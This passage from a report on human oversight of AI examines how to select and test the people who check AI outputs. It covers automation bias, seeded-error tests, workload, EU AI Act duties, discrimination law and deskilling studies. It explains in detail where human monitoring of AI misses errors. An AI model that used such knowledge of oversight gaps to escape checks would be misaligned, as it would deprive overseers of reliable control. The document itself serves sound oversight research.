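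Expertise in the subject helps somewhat more reliably, but takes years to acquire. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online participants on tutoring decisions. When the AI gave a wrong label, tutors answered wrongly 66% of the time and online participants 76%. When the AI also gave its reasons in writing, as a language model usually does, the two groups did not differ significantly. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, moderately experienced radiologists rated only 24.8% of images correctly after a wrong suggestion, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. They performed much more like inexperienced readers than very experienced ones, so a few extra years of experience may give little protection.

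Inexperienced people also have the most to gain from good advice. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* cites one study in which AI helped junior readers the most, and contrasts it with the mammogram results. An employer who excludes juniors because they are easily misled gives up those gains.

### The case for selection

Practice and teaching barely improve some skills. Kokje and colleagues note that neither regular experience nor training has been shown to make people better at matching faces, an ability that varies greatly between people. When an employer cannot teach a skill, the obvious alternative is to hire people who already have it.

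Psychologists who study complacency, such as Merritt and colleagues, hope to screen out people who tend to stop checking. If a small group accounts for a large share of the missed errors, excluding them would help more than lecturing everyone. A test is also a one-time expense, whereas bonuses, feedback and extra time cost money every month. But no one has yet shown that questionnaires can identify these people among job applicants. Seeded-error tests can identify people who are unable to find errors, but they may not reveal who will stop checking on the job, since anyone can be diligent for the hour a test takes.

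### The case for better working conditions

Experiments on working conditions are better at showing cause than most research on traits. Researchers randomly assign who gets the incentive or the new interface, so they know that it caused the difference between the groups. A correlation between accuracy and need for cognition, which is how much someone likes to think, could reflect many other things about the people who score high on it.

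Capable people can also do poorly because of how an employer sets up the job. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI tended to go wrong and look there, or to concentrate on borderline grades.

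Faas and colleagues used these workshops and research on job satisfaction to derive 12 considerations for designing oversight interfaces. Participants wanted to have a clear role, understand how the AI reached its decisions, contribute meaningfully and have contact with other overseers. These are sensible requests, and an overseer who is bored or confused will probably check the AI's decisions badly. But the workshops produced paper prototypes, and nobody measured whether these designs help people catch more errors.

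Time and authority have less experimental support than incentives do, but a good test score cannot make up for a lack of either.

### Green's argument against relying on overseers

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, thinks both camps are trying to fix a kind of human oversight that does not work. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 policies and argues that people cannot perform the oversight these policies require. People defer to algorithms and override them at the wrong times, even after training and instructions.

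Green also argues that if human oversight does not work, requiring it gives false reassurance, makes flawed algorithms look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors blame the person overseeing the algorithm. He proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work, and submit both to democratic review.

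Screening could make this worse. The hypothetical insurer used a respectable test to choose the best tenth of its applicants, and they still miss 32% of the errors. A manager may trust the result more because the hiring process was rigorous.

There is evidence against the strong version of Green's claim, some of which he acknowledges. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screened calls about child welfare overrode many of the mistaken risk scores that a faulty tool showed them. Screeners at the European airport that Buser and colleagues studied also found most of the items that auditors tried to smuggle past them. But results vary widely. In US Department of Homeland Security tests reported in 2015, screeners missed the smuggled items 67 times out of 70. So some people can do some kinds of oversight, but an employer needs to know whether its own overseers can do the job it has given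 them. Green is right to demand evidence of this, and an employer can partly provide it by publishing the share of deliberately planted errors that its overseers catch.

Some oversight problems also come from working conditions, such as schedules, that an employer can change. Discussing reviews of banned Gmail accounts, Green pointed out that the overseers "are on a tight schedule", according to Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

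### Whether the options add up

Redesigning a job can make screening less useful, because screening only helps if some people would do the job better than others. Cabrera and Raju contrast an assembly line, which makes good and bad workers perform much alike, with an advertising team, whose results depend heavily on who leads it.

Suppose the insurer introduces a checklist that raises the average catch rate from 60% to 70%, mostly by helping the weakest overseers, so that the spread falls from 15 points to 8. The same test, with a validity of .30, would then add 4.2 points instead of 7.9.

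| | Average catch rate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 60% |
| Screening only | 68% |
| Checklist only | 70% |
| Both | 74% |

The two together are still better than either alone, but worse than the 78% that the insurer would get by adding the separate gains. A design that helps the strongest people most would instead make screening more valuable. Buçinca and colleagues suspected that their designs worked this way, although the difference between their two groups could easily be due to chance.

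It therefore makes sense to improve the job first. The employer can then measure how much existing staff still differ in catching seeded errors, and put that figure into the formula before paying for a test. None of the experiments described here varied both selection and working conditions, so nobody has measured how the two interact in real oversight work.

The best person for the job may also depend on the AI system. In a 2024 study by Carragher and colleagues, cited by Kokje and colleagues, people who trusted automation more gained more from an AI's help in matching faces. An employer who had screened out trusting people would have lost some of this benefit. If the insurer replaces its AI with a much better one, the sceptics it selected could do worse than more trusting people would.

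### Teams that miss the same errors

The formula treats the team as a collection of individuals, which is reasonable if each output goes to one overseer. When two people check every output and either can reject it, the employer should also consider whether they miss the same errors.

Suppose two overseers each catch 70% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, both miss only 9% of errors, and the pair catches 91%. If their misses correlate at .50, the pair catches about 80%. Two slightly weaker overseers, who each catch 65% but whose misses are unrelated, would together catch 88%. However, a pair whose mistakes are unrelated also rejects more correct outputs. If each person rejects 5% of correct outputs, a pair with unrelated mistakes rejects almost 10%, and a pair whose mistakes correlate at .50 rejects about 7%.

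Mistakes tend to overlap because some cases are hard for everyone. In Kokje and colleagues' third experiment, people's unaided answers were wrong on 11% of the pairs that the AI got right and 26% of those it got wrong. But combining judges with different weaknesses can work very well. Kokje and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Phillips and colleagues in which averaging the judgements of one trained face examiner and an algorithm produced perfect accuracy, without the examiner having to decide whether to trust the algorithm.

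There seems to be no experiment on whether overseers with similar scores on need for cognition, trust or fluid intelligence miss the same errors. Shared gaps in knowledge are probably a bigger problem than similar scores. Two excellent reasoners who know nothing about drug interactions will both approve a dangerous prescription that a mediocre reasoner with a pharmacy degree might catch. An employer can look for shared gaps by recording which seeded errors each candidate misses, as well as how many, and can then hire people who catch errors the rest of the team misses.

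### When nobody can check the output

If no candidate can tell right outputs from wrong ones, their sensitivity does not vary. The formula then multiplies the test's validity by zero, so screening cannot help. This problem will become more common as organisations use AI for work that their own experts find difficult.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a study in which people were given the 122 questions on which an AI was least confident. The AI had answered 76 of them incorrectly. Seeing its leading answers helped people a lot on the questions it had got right, but did not meaningfully help on the others, where people adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

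Other participants answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the AI's answers, so they could not copy them. This group showed less sign of over-reliance, but it was 25 percentage points less accurate on the questions the AI had got right. It was not significantly more accurate on the questions the AI had got wrong, so dividing the work did not clearly help people find the errors.

Dividing the work might still help if people can do some of the parts. An overseer who cannot judge a long mathematical argument may be able to confirm that a cited theorem exists, or that a program passes its tests. Candidates would differ in how well they do these checks, so the employer could screen for that skill.

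The employer could also test whether candidates recognise when they cannot judge an output, by including in a seeded-error test a few outputs that nobody could verify from the file. The right response to these is to escalate. The film experiments suggest that many people would confidently accept them. It is unknown whether people who escalate in a test would also do so at work, particularly if the person they escalate to cannot check the output either.

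## Fairness and law when overseers are chosen by test

No law yet requires an organisation to test the people who oversee its AI. The EU's AI Act will require overseers of high-risk systems to be competent, in most cases from December 2027, but lets each organisation decide how to establish this. An employer who uses tests must follow employment law, under which a seeded-error test is much easier to defend than a questionnaire about trust or a timed reasoning test.

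### What the AI Act requires

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, who develops an AI system, and the deployer, who uses it. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to stay alert to automation bias, which the Act describes as a "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. They must also be able to override an output or stop the system, which Sterz and colleagues interpret as requiring causal power and self-control.

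According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Of these four, a selection test could measure only competence.

The rules are strictest for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities.

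Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) enacted it the following July, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| High-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | From 2 December 2027 |
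| AI in products under EU safety law (Annex I), such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market by then | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems meant for public authorities, including older ones | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The insurer in the earlier examples may never have these duties, because Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but does not mention water damage claims.

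The same regulation weakened a broader duty on AI literacy that has applied since February 2025. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". An employer can therefore comply without finding out what any one overseer knows.

Weak oversight can also create legal problems under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether a lender's decision depended decisively on an automated score, even though a person could formally decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, conclude that a decision can still count as automated even when the provider and deployer have met all their oversight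 duties under the AI Act. A lender whose overseers approve nearly everything therefore has a legal reason to find out whether they are actually reviewing the decisions.

### Whether anyone has to test oversight

The draft Act that Laux examined in 2023 set no exact qualifications or certificates for overseers, and neither does the final version. He thought a law covering every sector could perhaps do no more at the time. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies often point to an organisational chart and assume it proves their overseers are competent.

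Laux and Ruschemeier found that Article 14 appears to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They criticise it for making only the provider responsible for awareness of the bias, even though the deployer controls many of its causes, such as workload and training. They argue that deployers should share the duty. One measure they list for deployers is testing people's susceptibility to bias before choosing them for a role.

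They also see a risk of overcorrection. A provider that fears liability for automation bias could design its system to make overseers doubt everything. The needless rejections would then harm both the deployer and the people whose correct decisions were overturned. A legal test that counted only missed errors would encourage such designs.

It would be difficult to prove in court that an overseer was biased. One bad decision is rarely enough, because anybody can make a mistake. There is also no standardised test for automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier compare the problem to the dispute over whether the Implicit Association Test, which is meant to reveal unconscious prejudice, can predict behaviour. For now, they expect courts to rely on experts who review working conditions and records, such as time stamps that show how long each decision took.

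Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*, compare two ways for an auditor to check oversight. The auditor could use a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has been told about automation bias and whether there is a stop button. This takes little effort, but an organisation could tick every box and still have overseers who miss most errors. The auditor could instead have overseers monitor the system for a set time and check whether they detect and correct its bad outputs.

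Such trials need time and people trained in empirical research, which small companies rarely have, and the results may not apply to another workplace. Nobody has settled how often to repeat them, such as after each update of the AI or change of staff. In some cases there is also no agreed right answer, because fairness has several definitions and a decision cannot satisfy them all. Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist first and a trial where the checklist leaves doubt. They warn that without concrete standards, an organisation could present almost any arrangement as compliant after the fact.

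An article in The Parliament Magazine, written before the Act passed, proposed a much stronger rule. Each high-risk system would need randomised trials to show whether people can use its good advice and correct its bad advice. If oversight could not prevent a system's biases, nobody would be allowed to deploy it in that form. The final Act does not require this. Laux and Ruschemeier call empirical testing of each oversight scheme a possible "gold standard", but they expect legislators to be reluctant to require something so expensive.

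Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), recommends in a non-binding guide that systems include a "forced error mode" to test the judgement and possible overconfidence of the people who will use them. This is essentially a seeded-error test. The guide also recommends an assessment after training.

A draft European standard on human oversight has a clause headed "Testing for automation bias" and another on the competence of people who review biometric matches. The draft is listed in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) by DIN, the German standards body, which gives 7 October 2026 as the deadline for public comments. Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a provider who follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. However, a test for automation bias need not examine each overseer, because a provider could try out an interface on a sample of users rather than on the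 people a deployer later hires.

The European standards body CEN's draft *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2025) describes what an AI ethicist should be able to do, but there appears to be no equivalent for overseers in general.

### Adverse impact

An employer can discriminate unlawfully without meaning to. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court held that a power company had violated the Civil Rights Act, whatever its intentions, by requiring a high school diploma and passing scores on two general aptitude tests. These requirements excluded far more Black than White workers, and the company had not shown that they were related to job performance.

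A test has adverse impact if it excludes a much larger share of one group than of another. US agencies adopted a rule of thumb for this in 1978, in their *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*:

impact ratio = pass rate of the group in question ÷ pass rate of the group with the highest rate

If one group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of another's, the difference generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. For example, if 50% of men and 30% of women pass a test for overseers, the ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6, which is below the 0.8 threshold.

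The ratio of two groups' selection rates is unreliable when there are few applicants. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss an example in which an AI shortlists three of ten women and four of ten men. The ratio is 0.75, but one more woman on the shortlist would make the rates equal. For this reason, US courts usually also consider whether the difference could be due to chance.

Under US law, adverse impact alone doesn't make a test illegal. The employer can defend the test by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve it equally well with less adverse impact.

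EU law has a similar structure. A requirement that looks neutral but puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is lawful only if it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. But Laux and Ruschemeier point out that European courts have relied less on statistics and more on context and judges' intuition, so a ratio of 0.85 does not guarantee that a test is lawful there.

### Validity and group differences

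Employers have long faced a conflict between using predictive tests and hiring a diverse workforce. Sackett and colleagues, whose validity estimates were discussed earlier, also compiled differences in average scores between Black and White Americans. The table shows these differences, rounded, and the impact ratios they would produce if both groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width.

| Method | Validity | Difference in standard deviations | Impact ratio if half of White applicants pass | Impact ratio if one in ten passes |
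|---|---|---|---|---|
| General mental ability tests | .31 (.23 in a later update) | 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Work samples | .33 | 0.7 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Job knowledge tests | .40 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Structured interviews | .42 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Conscientiousness questionnaires | .19 | About 0 | About 1 | About 1 |

The differences between groups are averages, the groups overlap a great deal, and unequal schooling contributes to the gaps. But hiring only the top scorers magnifies even a small difference. A structured interview satisfies the four-fifths rule when half of White applicants pass but fails it when only one in ten do. The insurer, which gained most by testing 200 applicants for 20 posts, would also have the most adverse impact.

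Adding a questionnaire helps very little. Suppose the insurer combines a reasoning test that has a validity of .30 with a need for cognition scale that has a validity of .15 and no group difference. If it weights each by its validity and selects one in ten applicants, the impact ratio rises from 0.19 to about 0.23.

Psychologists still disagree about how well ability tests predict job performance. In a 2023 reply to Sackett and colleagues, Oh, Le and Roth argued that existing staff can have a much narrower range of scores than applicants, so failing to correct for this range restriction makes ability tests look worse than they are. Sackett and colleagues answered that researchers seldom have the information needed for a sound correction. The dispute has legal consequences, because a test that excludes many people is easier to justify if it predicts performance well.

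Work samples are not automatically fairer, as the table shows. A seeded-error test with a lot of difficult reading and arithmetic will probably produce group differences close to those of a reasoning test. Its legal advantage is that the employer can justify it by its content. If overseers spend their days checking claims, a well-made test of checking claims is clearly related to the job.

The *Uniform Guidelines* do not accept that kind of justification for tests of traits such as intelligence or personality. An employer would need evidence that scores correlate with job performance. No such evidence exists yet for trust propensity or need for cognition, and a small employer has too few overseers to produce it alone.

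US law also limits what employers can do about unequal results. Since 1991 it has barred them from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out a firefighters' promotion exam because too few Black candidates had scored high enough. An employer should therefore try the test on existing staff and look for unequal results before any applicant takes it.

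### US enforcement since 2025

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, the legal term for unintended discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints about workplace discrimination, then told its staff to close by the end of September any pending charges based only on disparate impact.

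The order did not repeal disparate impact law, which Congress wrote into the Civil Rights Act in 1991 and a president cannot remove. Rejected applicants can still sue, and many states have similar laws. American employers are now less likely to face a federal investigation, but a later administration could reverse the policy while applicants' test scores are still on file.

### Age, disability and personal data

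Fluid intelligence declines on average from early adulthood, while knowledge of a field can keep growing for decades. A timed reasoning test will therefore tend to exclude older applicants, including some who would recognise a wrong dosage immediately. EU law bans indirect age discrimination unless the employer can justify it. In the US, the Supreme Court has allowed employees to bring such claims, but some appeals courts have ruled that job applicants cannot.

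Time limits also disadvantage some people with disabilities. The UK Biobank reasoning test allows about nine seconds per question, and an applicant with dyslexia may spend much of that time reading. Employers in the US, the UK and the EU must make reasonable adjustments, such as extra time. If overseers have ten minutes per file at work, the employer will struggle to justify such a tight time limit on the test.

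The format of a test can discriminate against disabled applicants even without a time limit. In *Government Legal Service v Brookes* (2017), an applicant with Asperger's syndrome asked to give short written answers instead of taking a multiple-choice test of judgement. The employer refused, and a British appeal tribunal upheld the finding that it had discriminated against her. The employer was entitled to test her ability to make decisions, but could have done so in another way. A seeded-error test that allows only "accept" or "reject" could discriminate in the same way.

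Personality tests carry another risk in the US, where employers may not require a medical examination before offering someone a job. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), an appeals court ruled that the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, which can reveal mental disorders, was such an examination. The need for cognition scale is unlikely to count as one, because it asks whether people like solving problems. An employer who measured distrust with a clinical questionnaire about suspicion would have a much weaker legal defense.

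Under the GDPR, an employer needs a legal basis for collecting test scores and may collect only what is necessary for the purpose. Consent is rarely a good basis, because applicants may fear being rejected if they refuse. It is hard to argue that a questionnaire is necessary if it has no proven link to the work. If a computer scores the test and automatically rejects people, the GDPR's limits on automated decisions also apply. If the scoring uses AI, it may count as a high-risk system for hiring, which requires human oversight.

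Candidates can usually ask to see their data. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice held that an exam candidate's written answers and the examiner's comments on them are personal data, but that the questions as such are not. An employer can therefore disclose how a candidate did without revealing the seeded errors to the next applicant.

### Blaming the overseer

Screening can make a badly designed system look like a staffing problem. If an employer treats over-reliance as a character defect, each missed error seems to show that it hired the wrong person, and nobody asks why that person had only 15 seconds per case. A good score could make things worse for the overseer, since the employer can argue that the overseer had proved able to catch such errors.

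The Parliament Magazine's article opens with a case of this kind. In 2018, a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona. The car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes and alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision. US safety investigators found that the operator had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised the developer, Uber, for doing too little about the complacency that such a job predictably produces. Prosecutors charged the operator but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

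More careful selection might have found somebody who would have watched the road that night, but the job would still have meant sitting behind the wheel for hours with almost nothing to do. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports a working group's view that effective oversight depends on technical design, organisational context and the available interventions, as well as on the overseer's ability and motivation.

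Testing can also expose bad design, which is the best reply to the objection. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Forces selected pilots with demanding tests, yet some of them kept retracting the wheels of their bombers after landing. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis noticed that the controls for the wheels and the wing flaps were side by side and nearly identical, and proposed giving them different shapes. The pilots were harder to blame because they had already proved their ability.

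An employer can reason in the same way about seeded errors. If one overseer misses errors that most colleagues catch, that person may need help or a different job. If everyone passed a hard test at hiring but now misses the same errors, the cause is probably the workload, the interface or the AI. This reasoning works only if the employer looks at the whole team's results and is willing to act on them. A record on 20 seeded errors is also too imprecise to justify disciplining anyone.

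The AI Act gives overseers some help by requiring deployers to provide them with authority and support, as well as to choose competent people. An employer who can show excellent test scores but no evidence that overseers have enough time has met only part of this duty.

### Whose judgement a narrow team lacks

Overseers under the AI Act must protect fundamental rights as well as catch factual mistakes, and people's experience affects which decisions seem unfair to them. For example, an AI might flag benefit claims as suspicious when the claimant's income changes from week to week. An overseer who has worked irregular shifts may recognise that pattern as ordinary, while a team of quick reasoners who have always had a salary may all find the AI's explanation convincing.

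Choosing overseers who score high on the need for cognition scale could narrow a team. The scale's creators chose statements that separated university faculty from assembly line workers, so an employer who selects for high scores may partly be selecting for education and social class. The four-fifths rule would not reveal this, because it compares groups by race, ethnicity and sex. US and British discrimination law does not generally protect class.

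Some evidence suggests that outsiders notice problems that experts miss. In a talk summarised by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, the computer scientist Motahhare Eslami argued that formal audits often overlook harms to marginalised communities, and described studies in which ordinary users had found such harms. But these users were examining systems that affected them, so the studies don't show that a more varied team of employees would catch more errors. Laux and Ruschemeier list greater team diversity among the common strategies against bias, but nobody seems to have tested whether diverse teams catch more seeded errors.

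A more varied team also needs a way for its members' disagreements to affect the outcome. If each claim goes to one overseer, the person who would have recognised the shift worker's income may never see that claim. Laux recommends collective decisions as one safeguard against the failings of individual overseers, and an employer could use them only for cases where fairness is in dispute.

A test seeded only with wrong sums and misread dates will select people who are good at finding those kinds of error. An employer can also include decisions that claimants appealed and won, since these are errors that the people affected noticed and the organisation at first missed.

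## Whether traits and oversight skill last under prolonged AI use

An employer who hires an overseer based on a test score relies on that score for years, while the overseer works with AI every day. Nobody has yet shown that using AI changes how much adults enjoy thinking or how well they reason. The evidence is stronger that people do worse on their own right after relying on AI. It is less clear whether months of use do lasting harm, and the main field studies, of doctors looking for bowel growths, have produced conflicting results.

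### Four kinds of change

| What can change | Example | Consequence for the employer |
|---|---|---|
| The average level of a trait | Every overseer comes to enjoy thinking a little less | The hiring test still ranked people correctly, but the whole team may check less |
| People's order on the trait | Some overseers become keener on thinking and others less keen | Scores from hiring go out of date |
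| The skill needed to check outputs | Claims officers forget how to work out a payment | Overseers miss more errors even if their traits stay the same |
| The link between trait and performance | A new AI model stops making arithmetic errors and starts inventing precedents | A test that used to predict performance no longer does |

Matthes, Keller and Preckel (2026), in *The Development of Need for Cognition in Elementary to Secondary Education*, stress that stability in how people rank on a trait is different from stability in the group's average. If every overseer's need for cognition fell by the same amount, the employer would still have hired the highest scorers but might have a worse team. If half the team rose and half fell by the same amount, the average would not show the change.

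### How well adults keep their order

Rank-order stability is how closely people keep the same ranking on a trait between two measurements over time. Researchers usually express it as the correlation between the two sets of scores.

Most of the evidence on the stability of need for cognition comes from schoolchildren. Matthes and colleagues followed 8,410 pupils in Luxembourg and found very low stability, but their review of earlier studies suggests that stability is higher among older pupils. One of those studies, by Bergold and colleagues (2023), followed 476 pupils through the last years of secondary school. For adults, the closest substitute is openness to experience, which *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?* measured three times over six years.

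Fluid intelligence has a much larger literature. In 2024, Breit and colleagues combined 205 longitudinal studies of cognitive abilities, including fluid reasoning.

| Measure | People | Interval | Retest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for cognition | Children in Luxembourg, from age 8 | 2 years | .24 to .30 |
| Need for cognition | Older secondary pupils | 1 year | .62 to .76 |
| Need for cognition | Older secondary pupils | 2.5 years | .59 |
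| Openness to experience | Medical students | Year 1 to Year 3 | .74 |
| Openness to experience | Medical students | Year 1 to Year 6 | .62 |
| Cognitive abilities | Adults aged about 20 | 5 years | .76 |
| UK Biobank reasoning test | Middle-aged and older adults | About 4 years | .65 |
| Trust propensity towards machines | Adults | A year or more | Apparently none published |

Most of these data predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they show how stable the traits were when few people could delegate their thinking to a chatbot.

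In *A longitudinal study on the stability of the need for cognition*, Bruinsma and Crutzen (2018) measured need for cognition in 5,746 people aged 16 and over, surveying them five times between 2008 and 2014. Average scores on a seven-point scale changed little over the six years, rising by 0.24 among people under 25 and falling by 0.06 among those aged 25 to 49 and by 0.10 among older people.

Matthes and colleagues also list correlations of .11 to .19 from this study as evidence of stability, but they probably misread them. These are autoregressive correlations, reported alongside models that fit a separate trajectory to each person. In such a model, the correlation can measure how far a temporary departure from someone's own trajectory carries over to the next survey. It can therefore be low even if adults keep nearly the same rank order, whereas an ordinary correlation that low between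 surveys would mean they hardly keep it at all.

Ordinary retest correlations, by contrast, make traits look less stable than they are when the test is imprecise. Lodder, Kupper and colleagues point out in *Assessing the temporal stability of psychological constructs* that most methods of assessing stability ignore measurement error. The UK Biobank reasoning test has an internal consistency of only .62, so a retest correlation of .65 over four years is about as high as anyone could expect, even if people's ranking in reasoning ability had not changed.

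Fluid intelligence is therefore the safest of the three traits to measure only once, at hiring. Need for cognition probably changes more, and an employer would be guessing about whether trust propensity stays stable.

### Unaided performance after a few minutes of AI help

The best-designed studies of AI's effects are also the shortest. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, randomly assigned 1,222 people to solve problems with or without GPT-5. The assistant had the solution to each problem, so people could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After 5 to 12 problems, the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone worked on three more alone.

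| | Solved alone, after AI help | Solved alone, no AI at any point | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI at any point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Experiment 2, fractions | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Experiment 3, reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

About half of the gap in each experiment comes from skipped questions rather than wrong answers. Neither skipping nor a wrong answer carried a penalty, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of reduced persistence. In the second experiment, however, the difference in skipping was not statistically significant.

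The first experiment exaggerates the harm from AI use. Liu and colleagues removed anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak solvers in the AI group could pass by copying the AI's answers. As a result, 26% of the control group was removed and only 3% of the AI group. The second experiment fixed this with a test at the start, and the gap between the groups shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

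How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those with access said they mainly asked for answers, and that group later solved 65% of the problems alone. People who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. But participants chose how to use the AI, so the gap may reflect other differences between them. Someone in a hurry, for example, would both copy answers and give up early.

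The drop has two plausible explanations. People who have just received instant answers may find unaided work unusually tedious, an effect that might wear off by the next morning. Or they may have missed the practice that the control group got from solving a dozen problems and seeing their mistakes corrected. Missed practice would add up over a career and would matter most to new overseers, since a claims officer with ten years' experience has already had the practice.

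Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so their study doesn't show how long the effect lasts or whether it grows with daily use. They cite two longer experiments, by Bastani and colleagues and by Barcaui, in which students who had studied with AI later did worse without it. Those students were learning new material, so the experiments don't establish that people lose skills they already have when they use AI.

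All of these experiments also measured how well people solved problems, and none required them to find an AI's error. They therefore don't show whether an overseer who can no longer work out a payment alone is worse at noticing a wrong one, though this is probably true.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of experienced professionals over several months. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

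The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience. If the AI tool caused the fall, even people with long experience can lose some of their skill within months.

But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each examination took.

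Some detailed results also fit a change in circumstances better than a loss of skill. Even with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, fewer than without it a few months earlier, although that difference was not significant after adjustment. The fall in detection without AI was also very uneven. The five women's rate fell 15 points, from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's rate fell from 25.2% to the same 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the largest falls, at the centres that had started highest, could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

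*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of the medical literature, found no direct evidence of lost skill other than this study. Two other studies of the same task found no lasting loss.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

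| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after AI use ended than before it began, but this doesn't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the interval for the change runs from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 2, so it overlaps with the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors gained an average of 17 months' practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss.

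The other study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed doctors at one centre for three years and more than 4,700 matched examinations. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who were good at finding adenomas to begin with got better. Some of the researchers had helped develop the AI. (The editorial contrasts this with a decline among "less experienced" doctors in Poland, which is wrong, since all of them were veterans.)

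Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped. Perhaps regular use makes people less attentive without destroying what they know, and they recover when they stop using it. Such recovery would help doctors who give up AI, but an overseer uses it every day and so is more like the Polish doctors.

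### How trust changes with use

An employer can expect a person's current trust in AI to change, because a sensible person's trust depends on how well the system works. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports a three-wave survey in which people came to see AI as more reliable, while some of their other ratings fell towards the middle of the scale. The AI probably improved between waves, so people may have been right to trust it more. Neither result shows whether the people who trusted AI most at the start still trusted it most at the end, which is what an employer needs to know when selecting people.

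In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people who began with high trust tended to report less after a single session, and those in the middle tended to report more. The researchers suggest that experience brought people's trust into line with the AI's performance. But the drop may have another explanation, because some people score high on any questionnaire partly by luck, and they will usually score lower the second time even if nothing has happened in between.

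Longer field studies suggest that experience with AI affects people differently. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes one in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI although they knew it made mistakes. In another, chess players improved or stagnated depending on how they used an AI's feedback. If overseers vary in the same way, people who scored equally when hired could differ more after a year on the job. The paper also notes that researchers studying repeated use have mostly examined whether people rely on the AI when they should, and have neglected whether people can still reason without it.

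### Why a one-time survey cannot show change

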